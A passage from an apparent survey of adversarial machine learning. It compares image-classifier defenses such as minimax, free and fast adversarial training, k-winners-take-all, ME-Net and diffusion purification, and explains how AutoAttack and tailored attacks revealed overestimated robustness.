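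A test can also be labeled "white-box" when the attacker doesn't know about the defense. The winner of the 2017 contest in which random resizing came second was a denoiser, a network that cleans each image before classification. Its designers' "white-box" test used images computed on the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 and measured 75% accuracy. Because the denoiser is differentiable, they could then run ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

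### Too little effort on the minimax baseline

The mismatches so far make the cheap defense look better than it is. A comparison can also be misleading because the minimax-trained network is weaker than it could be.

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured robustness throughout. Accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 of 200, when the schedule first reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight update). By the end it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images was still improving, a pattern they named robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak gains eight points and saves nearly half the computation.

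The effect was larger on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, training a publicly released network further lowered its accuracy under attack from 37.3% to 14.5%.

Using test scores to choose when to stop training would be cheating, so they also held out 1,000 training images and used those to decide. A smaller network stopped this way scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% at its best point during training.

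Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent gains over minimax training. One of those gains came from TRADES, whose reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 many researchers saw as a substantial advance. But the published TRADES code already stopped training soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Minimax training with early stopping scored 57.7% with the same architecture and 20-step attack as in the TRADES paper. The only addition that clearly helped was 500,000 extra unlabelled images, which raised a smaller network's best accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%.

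The 2018 baseline of 47% came from a network trained for the full schedule, so it understates what minimax training could do at the time. With early stopping, minimax training would have beaten logit squeezing's 52.3% under 20-step PGD by about five points.

Other training details matter almost as much. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings used in 21 papers and found training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs, batches of 32 to 256 images, and three strengths of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. When they varied only weight decay, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased a minimax-trained network's accuracy under 10-step PGD from 49.5% to 56.6%. Clean accuracy barely changed, so a developer who tuned weight decay on clean images would not notice its effect on robustness.

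The same setting can decide which method wins. These are accuracies on one architecture at 8/255 under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled:

| Weight decay | Minimax training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

TRADES leads by about two points when both methods use the same value. Minimax training leads by 1.3 points if it alone gets the better value, and TRADES leads by 5.1 if only TRADES gets it. Rice and colleagues probably underrated TRADES slightly. It seems to help, but much less than an untuned comparison would suggest.

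### Free adversarial training

"Adversarial Training for Free!" cuts the cost of minimax training without giving up the inner attack. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the input image at almost no extra cost. Ordinary minimax training uses separate passes for the two. Shafahi and colleagues use one pass for both:

1. Add the current change δ to a batch of images, and run the network forwards and backwards once.
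2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move every value in δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the same batch m times.
5. Go on to the next batch, using the last δ as the starting point.

Dividing the number of epochs by m, the number of times each image is repeated, keeps the total computation equal to that of ordinary training. The weights change between attack steps, so the attack is less exact than PGD, but the network still trains on increasingly damaging versions of each image over the m repeats.

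Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | 20-step PGD, 10 restarts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 33.41% | 816 |
| **Free, m = 8** | **85.96%** | **46.82%** | **46.33%** | **785** |
| **7-step minimax** | **87.25%** | **45.84%** | **45.53%** | **5,418** |

With eight repeats, free training matches the robustness of minimax training in about a seventh of the time, but loses one point of clean accuracy. Restarting the attack ten times lowers its score by only half a point, so few images had an adversarial example that a single run would usually miss. On CIFAR-100, free training scored 25.9% under 20-step PGD, three points more than 7-step minimax training. On ImageNet, it reached 40% accuracy under PGD after two days on four GPUs, far fewer than earlier groups had used. But the ImageNet perturbation budget was 2/255, an eighth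 of the 16/255 used for adversarial logit pairing.

### Fast adversarial training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) observed in *Fast is better than free* that free training produces networks that resist PGD, even though it takes single steps of full size, much like the single-step training that had failed against PGD. They suspected the starting point made the difference, since free training never starts its attack from the unaltered image.

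The method in "Fast Is Better Than Free" starts each input value at a random point within the budget, takes one gradient step of 1.25ε, clips the result to the budget, and updates the weights. It needs two backward passes per batch. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random first step in 2017 without success, but they used a more restricted starting point and a different step size.

Wong and colleagues tested their networks with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, again at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

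| Training attack | Clean | Under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| **One step of 10/255 from a random start** | **83.81%** | **46.06%** | **12.2** |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
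| **7-step minimax** | **82.46%** | **50.69%** | **68.8** |

The paper describes fast training as as effective as PGD-based training. That is true compared with the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but the last row of the table is evidence against it. All six networks were trained with the same general speed-ups: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. With these speed-ups, minimax training is 4.6 points more accurate than fast training and takes less than six times as long.

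Most of the saved time came from the speed-ups rather than the one-step attack. The original 7-step minimax training took 4,966 minutes, on a different network, and the speed-ups alone brought that down to 69 minutes. Replacing seven steps with one saved another 57 minutes.

Pang and colleagues later compared all three methods on one large architecture, with the same weight decay:

| Training | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | Drop |
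|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 82.93% | 48.48% | 44.06% | 4.4 points |
| Free, m = 4 | 88.17% | 48.90% | 45.66% | 3.2 points |
| Minimax | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 4.4 points |

If the cheap methods owed their scores to gradient masking, the stronger attacks should have lowered those scores more than they lowered minimax training's. They didn't, which is good evidence that the robustness is real, though there is less of it than with minimax training. Fast training scores eight points lower, but it ran for 15 epochs with two passes per batch, compared with 110 epochs and eleven passes for minimax training. By that count, it used about a fortieth of the computation. That makes it an excellent choice for someone who needs many moderately robust networks for experiments.

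### Catastrophic overfitting

The two 0.00% rows in Wong and colleagues' table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes how a network in single-step training gains robustness for a while, then suddenly loses all resistance to PGD. The network has learned to beat the single-step attack, so training still looks successful while accuracy under PGD drops to zero. Robust overfitting is a different problem, which lowers robust accuracy by several points over many epochs and also affects multi-step training.

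Wong and colleagues preserved some robustness by stopping training before the collapse. The network trained on attacks that started from the original image then had 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.14% on clean images, because training had stopped so early.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start helps by making the total change to the input smaller, rather than by exposing the network to more varied attacks. A single gradient describes the loss well only near the point where the attacker computes it, and a smaller change stays closer to that point.

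The arithmetic fits the table. Take a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and a gradient that points upward.

- A step of 8 from the original image always changes the value by exactly 8.
- A step of 10 from a random start between −8 and 8 ends between 2 and 18 before clipping. Starts above −2, or 62.5% of them, end at the limit of 8, and the rest end between 2 and 8. Over a whole image, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 11% less than the maximum.
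- A step of 16 from any start in that range ends at 8 or more, so after clipping the change is always 8.

The two settings that always use the full budget are the two that collapsed.

Shortening the step modestly is not enough at larger budgets. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that at 16/255, a network trained with the random start scored 22.24% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, while one trained with 10-step PGD scored 30.65%. Smaller steps help, and *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that steps of 4/255 avoid the collapse even without a random start. But training against an attack that uses half the budget prepares the network less well for one that uses all of it. Other remedies add a penalty to the training loss, or use extra memory to save changes from earlier in training and start each attack from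 them.

Researchers still use both free training and single-step training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which studies robust models as sources of attacks on other models, uses free training as its version of minimax training. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast adversarial training method, includes plain single-step training among its baselines to see which methods overcome catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues described this collapse six years earlier, and it is still the main problem that a new single-step method has to prevent.

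### A single-step model built to mask its gradients

Single-step training can also fail in a way that PGD does not reveal. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) deliberately built such a failure in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. Their Mask-AT procedure adds random noise of up to several times the perturbation budget to each CIFAR-10 image, takes one gradient step, clips the result to 8/255, and trains the network on it with smoothed labels.

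Without label smoothing, and with noise of up to six times the budget, the network had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With labels that gave the true class only 25% probability, it scored about 75% and kept its high clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' best minimax-trained model scored 74%. The small network, which used single-step training, reached a similar score because PGD stopped finding its adversarial examples, not because it was equally robust.

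Naseer and colleagues argue that softened labels weaken the gradients during training, so the loss surface becomes smooth close to the training images but not further out. An attack that starts near an image then gets little useful direction from the gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget. When they trained with ten attack steps instead of one, this gradient masking decreased considerably.

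Label smoothing is not harmful in itself. When Pang and colleagues added a mild amount to multi-step minimax training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.19% to 53.00%. They still recommend careful evaluation whenever label smoothing is used, because it has a known link with gradient masking.

Naseer and colleagues suspected the same gradient masking in two published defenses that combine single-step attacks with strong label smoothing. Both defenses generally passed the four checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed for detecting it. To test them further, Naseer and colleagues built an attack that uses a second network, without masked gradients, to guide the search on the defended network. The attack significantly reduced the defenses' accuracy, and it needs neither restarts nor many steps.

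## Standard attacks and tailored attacks, 2019–2020

By 2019 a published robustness score meant little until someone other than the designers had re-tested the defense, and few people did. Carlini and colleagues estimated that ten papers proposed new defenses for every one that re-examined earlier defenses. Re-testing was also slow. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as evaluating them.

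As a remedy, some researchers built a fixed set of strong attacks that anyone could run without tuning. Others argued that each defense should be tested with an attack designed for it, and showed how to design one.

### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues' guidelines are a checklist of mistakes that had each spoiled several published evaluations. They call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" because a useless defense could pass every item, and minimax training, one of the strongest defenses known, does not pass them all.

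Their main demand is that designers attack the complete defense, knowing how it works, and try as hard as they can to break it. Running existing attacks on default settings doesn't meet this demand, because other people tuned those attacks against older defenses. Testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defense doesn't meet it either. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their earlier study of ten detectors to show that some failed even against it, and they now ask others not to cite that study in support of such tests.

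One way to check whether an attack ran long enough is to double the number of steps and see whether more attacks succeed. The 20-step attack on the squeezed network of Shafahi and colleagues was too short, since 40 steps did clearly more damage. Carlini and colleagues add that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Another item concerns how to combine several attacks. Suppose two attacks each defeat 40 of 100 images. If they defeat the same 40, robust accuracy is 60%. If they defeat different images, it is 20%. A paper that lists each attack on its own line would show 60% twice in both cases. The guidelines therefore ask for the worst result on each image:

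$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\, \min_{a}\, s_a(x_i)$$

Here s_a(x_i) is 1 if image x_i survives attack a and 0 otherwise. Adding attacks helps only if they work differently. PGD with and without a random start will mostly succeed on the same images, so the checklist also includes a transfer attack, an attack that uses no gradients, and one that uses only the model's final answer.

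Several items test the attack instead of the defense. If a defense is random, the designer should fix the random choices and confirm that the attack then succeeds. A new attack should first break a model known to be weak. A comparison with an earlier defense should use the re-measured score, because the original one is wrong.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could overestimate robustness. They attributed this to the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defense, so they built one, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it.

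Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. For a run of 100 steps it works like this:

1. Start with a step of twice the perturbation budget, or 16/255 for the usual 8/255.
2. Pause at checkpoints after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found has not improved since.
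4. After halving, continue from the point with the highest loss so far.

The large early steps search the whole allowed region, and the small later steps climb the highest peak found. This schedule suits the many-peaked loss surfaces that Mosbach and colleagues had found in networks trained with logit squeezing.

The two versions of Auto-PGD use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the logits are very large. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

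$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the highest wrong class's logit minus the logit of the true class y. The denominator is the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 9 and the next two classes have 6 and 3, the loss is (6 − 9)/(9 − 3), or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5, and adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is negative when the model classifies the input correctly and positive when it doesn't. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time, and tries nine of them.

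The choice of loss affected attack strength more than the step size did. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD on 43 models, giving both the same number of steps and restarts. With cross-entropy loss, the models' average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%, even without targeting particular classes.

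The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, and succeeds if that change is within the allowed size. The fourth, Square Attack, is a gradient-free random search run with 5,000 queries per image. Kanai and colleagues also used this attack.

### Dividing the logits by a constant

Croce and Hein divided the logits of a CIFAR-10 model, which Atzmon and others had published in 2019, by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to show how much the scale of the logits can distort a robustness score. The division doesn't change any of the model's predictions. At each scale, they ran 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

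With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD left accuracy at about 79%, barely below the model's 81.3% on clean images. Dividing the logits restored the gradient, and the measured accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy under the full AutoAttack was 40.22%, so PGD on the original logits had missed adversarial examples for at least 39% of the test images. Defensive distillation had produced the same vanishing gradient.

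The paper that introduced this model reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, only three points above the AutoAttack result. But anyone who ran standard PGD on the released model would have thought it far more robust than minimax-trained models.

Rescaling the logits doesn't fix every weak attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tried it on a defense that trains the network to place each class near its own fixed point. The top logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of distillation. Dividing the logits cut accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then wrote a loss that pulls the image directly towards another class's point, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

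### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and a version using slightly more compute gave a lower accuracy in all but one. For 13 models the score fell by more than ten points. The exception in their main results differed from the reported accuracy by 0.03 points, and that model's designers had tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

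Some of the models with the largest falls had much higher published scores than minimax training. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) describes a method that generates the altered training images without using their labels, and alters a whole batch together instead of one image at a time. Adversarial interpolation training and bilateral adversarial training are other variants of adversarial training, and the bilateral method was presented as a step towards faster training. A fourth defense, k-winners-take-all, changes the network's activation function.

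The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 (0.031 for k-winners-take-all), with rows ordered by published score. The four middle columns show the accuracy that remained under each attack alone.

| Defense | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR with targets | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
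| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| **Minimax training** | **47.04%** | **44.75%** | **44.28%** | **44.75%** | **53.10%** | **44.04%** |
| Free adversarial training | 46.19% | 43.66% | 41.64% | 43.44% | 51.95% | 41.47% |
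| Fast adversarial training | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |

Minimax training moves from fifth place in the published scores to first under AutoAttack. Adversarial interpolation, which led it by almost 22 points, now trails it by more than seven. Free and fast adversarial training, the two low-compute methods whose scores had held up in earlier re-tests, lose 4.7 and 2.9 points, similar to minimax training's 3.0.

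Changing the attack's loss and targeting specific wrong classes exposed the weakness of the top three defenses. A better step size alone would not have done so, because Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left them with higher accuracy than their original papers had reported. On feature scattering, switching from cross-entropy to an untargeted DLR loss lowered accuracy from 64.42% to 48.96%, and targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered it to 37.29%. On the minimax-trained model, the same three attacks gave accuracies within two points of each other.

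The weaker attacks had already given a warning sign. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs, yet it did more damage on each of the top four defenses than the cross-entropy attack, which uses the gradient. It did much less on the minimax-trained, free and fast models. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a sign of gradient masking.

Croce and Hein also tested six models with random components, three of them at two perturbation budgets. For the other three, they averaged 20 gradients at every step. All nine scores were lower than the published ones, seven of them by more than ten points. The most robust models in the whole test were variations on minimax training, and those that improved the most used additional training data.

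### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

AutoAttack mostly exposed defenses whose designers had relied on weak attacks. Almost no defense paper included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined these better evaluations. They picked thirteen recent defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for the variety of their ideas, before knowing which they could circumvent. They circumvented all thirteen, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results.

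They did it without inventing new techniques. Designers often took an attack that had broken some earlier defense and ran it on their own without asking whether it still fitted. Some of the remaining mistakes were very simple. One defense trains several networks with an extra loss term that makes their predictions more diverse. Its paper reported 30.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.02, compared with 27.8% for an adversarially trained model, but the attack took only ten steps of a tenth of the budget each. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested it at a budget of 0.01 and improved the attack a little at a time:

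| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

The last attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image.

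Other mistakes were hard to spot. One defense uses adversarial training to build a separate detector for each class, and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Tramèr and colleagues thought its designers had done everything right and expected it to withstand their attacks. But the designers' attack raised the score of the highest-scoring wrong detector and ignored the true class's detector. It could therefore waste its perturbation budget raising all the scores equally, which improves the loss but leaves the prediction unchanged. An attack whose loss compared the target class's score with the others cut accuracy from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

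### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to spoil the gradient on purpose. They took it that accurate networks will always have adversarial examples, and asked whether a network could make them hard to find instead of removing them. Their defense changes only the activation function, the operation that a network applies to the outputs of each layer. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative outputs to zero. Their function keeps the k largest outputs of the layer and sets all the others to zero:

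$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer produces 3.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.20, and k is 2. The next layer receives 3.00, 1.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 1.02, the next layer instead receives 3.00, 0, 1.02 and 0 and applies different weights. Its outputs therefore jump, which can change the winners in every later layer. Between jumps the network is linear, and the gradient describes only that small piece. Xiao and colleagues proved that the wider a randomly initialised layer is, the smaller the change needed to switch its winners.

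The defense adds little computation, since finding the k largest outputs takes about as long as applying ReLU. The network trains in the usual way, though small values of k require some extra fine-tuning. In every test that Xiao and colleagues ran, k-winners-take-all networks kept more accuracy than ReLU networks, with or without adversarial training. They also argued that BPDA, an attack that replaces a hard-to-differentiate component with a smooth approximation, would fail here because they knew of no such approximation and the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer.

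Tramèr and colleagues attacked two released networks that keep the largest 10% of outputs in each layer. The published accuracy at 8/255 was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. They doubted the original tests, which used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. The black-box test used images computed on an independently trained copy of the network. Such images typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or lower.

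Their own attack took shape in stages:

1. They ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.
2. They plotted the lead of the true class along a random direction, for changes of up to 0.1% of the input. The lead stayed level, jumped, and stayed level again.
3. They concluded that the gradient was correct but applied to a single plateau, so an attack would have to measure the slope over a much wider area.
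4. At each step of the final attack, they averaged over 20,000 random points around the image, in pairs on opposite sides, with a standard deviation equal to the budget of 8/255.

(Their text describes estimating the slope from differences in the model's outputs, while the formula they print averages exact gradients at the random points. Differences in outputs would capture the jumps between plateaus, which exact gradients miss.)

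After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. With adversarial training alone, the same architecture keeps over 40% accuracy, so a change to the activation function that added little computation had removed nearly all the robustness that the training should have provided. The jumps probably hindered the attack used during training, as they had hindered the attacks in the original tests, so it found few damaging images and the network never learned to resist them.

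k-winners-take-all did not protect against black-box attackers either, though its designers claimed that it would. Mahmood and colleagues chose it for their tests because it would have been the first case of gradient masking that worked against both kinds of attacker. In Croce and Hein's test, Square Attack did more damage to it than any of the three attacks that use gradients.

### ME-Net and adversarial training

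ME-Net, published in 2019, also made adversarial training worse, though its designers had tested it fairly thoroughly. It deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random, then fills the gaps using matrix completion. The classifier trains on the repaired images. When ME-Net is combined with adversarial training, PGD attacks every training image and uses BPDA to get past the repair step.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the idea closely resembled the random filters that had failed in 2018. The designers had used BPDA and random restarts, but had not averaged the gradient over different deletions. Restarts don't replace averaging, because each step still follows the gradient for one random choice of pixels.

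| Attack at 8/255 | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA, 200 steps | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA, averaged over 40 deletions per step | 15% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone keeps over 40% accuracy on this architecture. Under the first attack, ME-Net seems to raise that accuracy by as much as ten points, but under the second it lowers it by at least eight. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak because, like the first attack, it did not average over deletions.

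Part of ME-Net's robustness was real, though far less than published. Attacks on the classifier alone, without the deletion and repair steps, could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinarily trained classifier would score about 0%. This is an interesting finding about training on damaged images, because the classifier had never trained on attacked ones.

### The dispute over automating attacks

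Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their informal rule is that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They therefore argue that tests with existing attacks are only a sanity check and belong in an appendix. Croce and Hein intend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack. Both sides can agree that failing AutoAttack is enough to reject a defense. They differ over how much weight to give a pass, and over whether designers should focus on running a common test or inventing their own.

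Four defenses appear in both studies. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that on two of them AutoAttack succeeded only partly where their own attacks succeeded completely. The final published figures look better for AutoAttack:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 18.50% | 0.16% |
| Fixed points for each class | 0.00% | under 0.5% |
| Diverse networks | 0.00% | 0% |
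| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |

The comparison is rough because the two teams used different networks for k-winners-take-all, and perhaps for ME-Net, and different perturbation budgets for the diverse networks (0.02 for AutoAttack and 0.01 for the tailored attack). Only k-winners-take-all shows a large gap. Tramèr and colleagues may have been looking at an earlier version of AutoAttack.

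Some of the gap between standard and tailored attacks on k-winners-take-all comes from the amount of computation rather than the design of the attack. The tailored attack evaluated 20,000 points at each of 100 steps, or two million per image, which is 400 times the 5,000 queries Square Attack used. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. A fixed attack needs a fixed compute budget, and any budget small enough to use on every new model will be too small for some of them.

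AutoAttack has a more basic limit. It only tries to change the predicted class, so it can't be applied directly to a defense that also rejects suspicious inputs. One such detector, published in 2019, adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift too much. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the decision boundary, so noise easily changes the prediction. PGD pushes much further and produces abnormally confident predictions, which noise also disturbs. The detector reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these altered images, and none after Tramèr and colleagues averaged the attack over the noise.

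The result of a tailored attack depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and scores from different attacks are hard to compare. Tailored attacks may also contain mistakes. For two years, the published attack on stochastic activation pruning relied on a faulty copy of the defense, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) repeats the warning that adaptive evaluations can contain bugs.

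The thirteen defenses are evidence for Croce and Hein's side. Most of their designers had already run adaptive attacks and still overestimated robustness, so telling designers to attack their own work harder was not enough. Few had as much experience as Tramèr and colleagues, and all had a reason to stop once their attacks failed. AutoAttack doesn't let designers choose when to stop, which is probably why it became the standard scoring attack on RobustBench. For a defense with ordinary gradients and no detector, its score is usually close to what a specialist would find. For a defense that is random, discontinuous or able to reject inputs, passing AutoAttack is weak evidence of robustness until someone has designed an attack for that defense.

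Later work tried to improve both remedies. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that defeat the most additional images per step. On 44 of 45 leading RobustBench models, its sets did at least as well as existing ones, and on 29 they gave the lowest accuracy known. But the program picks from a list of existing attacks and builds its sets on ordinary adversarially trained models. It does not analyze a new defense to find its weaknesses, which Tramèr and colleagues, writing before AI agents could produce attacks, thought only people could do.

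*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check for tailored attacks. The designer plants adversarial examples in the defense, then runs the same attack that the evaluation used. If the attack fails to find them, it is too weak to support any claim of robustness.

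## Image defenses that passed the standard attack, 2021–2026

AutoAttack and RobustBench made it hard for an image defense to score well merely because its logits were large or the attack stopped too early. Two later defenses still matched or beat the best minimax-trained networks under AutoAttack without training on attacked images. Both depended on randomness and on components whose gradients are misleading or hard to compute, which AutoAttack's fixed settings handle poorly.

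### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images before classification. Their defense, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Shrink the values of the image x slightly and add Gaussian noise z, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · z.
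2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps to remove the noise.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, the defense added as much noise as the diffusion model's schedule reaches after 100 of its 1,000 steps. With the usual schedule, that noise has a standard deviation of about 40 on the 0–255 scale, five times the largest change an attacker can make to a pixel value at ε = 8/255. The noise should mask the attacker's change, so that the denoiser restores the picture without it. With too much noise, the denoiser may restore a different object.

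A developer can use DiffPure without any additional training by downloading both the diffusion model and the classifier. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best minimax-trained network of the same architecture that used no extra real images. They tested 512 images, which gives a sampling error of about two points. DiffPure also did well against attacks it had not been trained to resist. When the attacker slightly warped the image instead of changing its colours, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on ℓ∞ changes.

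*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reports that when the denoising steps were made deterministic, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. The paper takes this to mean that randomness makes the defense stronger, but it could also mean that randomness had kept the attack from working.

### Getting a usable gradient

To compute a gradient through the purifier, an attacker normally has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked a related defense that used 1,500 steps and ran out of GPU memory after 150. Because of this memory limit, earlier evaluators had used approximate gradients.

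One approximation was BPDA with the identity, which assumes that the purifier's output is close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression but not of diffusion models. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that the average ℓ2 distance between attacked CIFAR-10 images and the originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after it. The purifier therefore produces a different picture, usually of the same class, instead of recovering the original.

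For their main result, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the denoising process and needs little memory. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients through a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Under PGD averaged over the defense's randomness, the defense's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the gradient from the shortened purifier.

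Accuracy under AutoAttack was still 63.60% even with the better gradient, so Lee and Kim recommended averaged PGD for these defenses. It is unclear why the two attacks differed. Du and colleagues later found that Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, was about as strong as PGD when both used exact gradients and averaged over 20 random runs.

Exact gradients became practical with checkpointing. The attacker saves only the image and the random noise at each denoising step, then recomputes one step at a time on the way back. Memory use stays constant and the running time doubles. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked DiffPure this way with 200 PGD steps, averaging 20 runs at each step. The estimates for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are:

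| Evaluation | Attack and gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD, exact | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Auto-PGD, exact | 45.69% |

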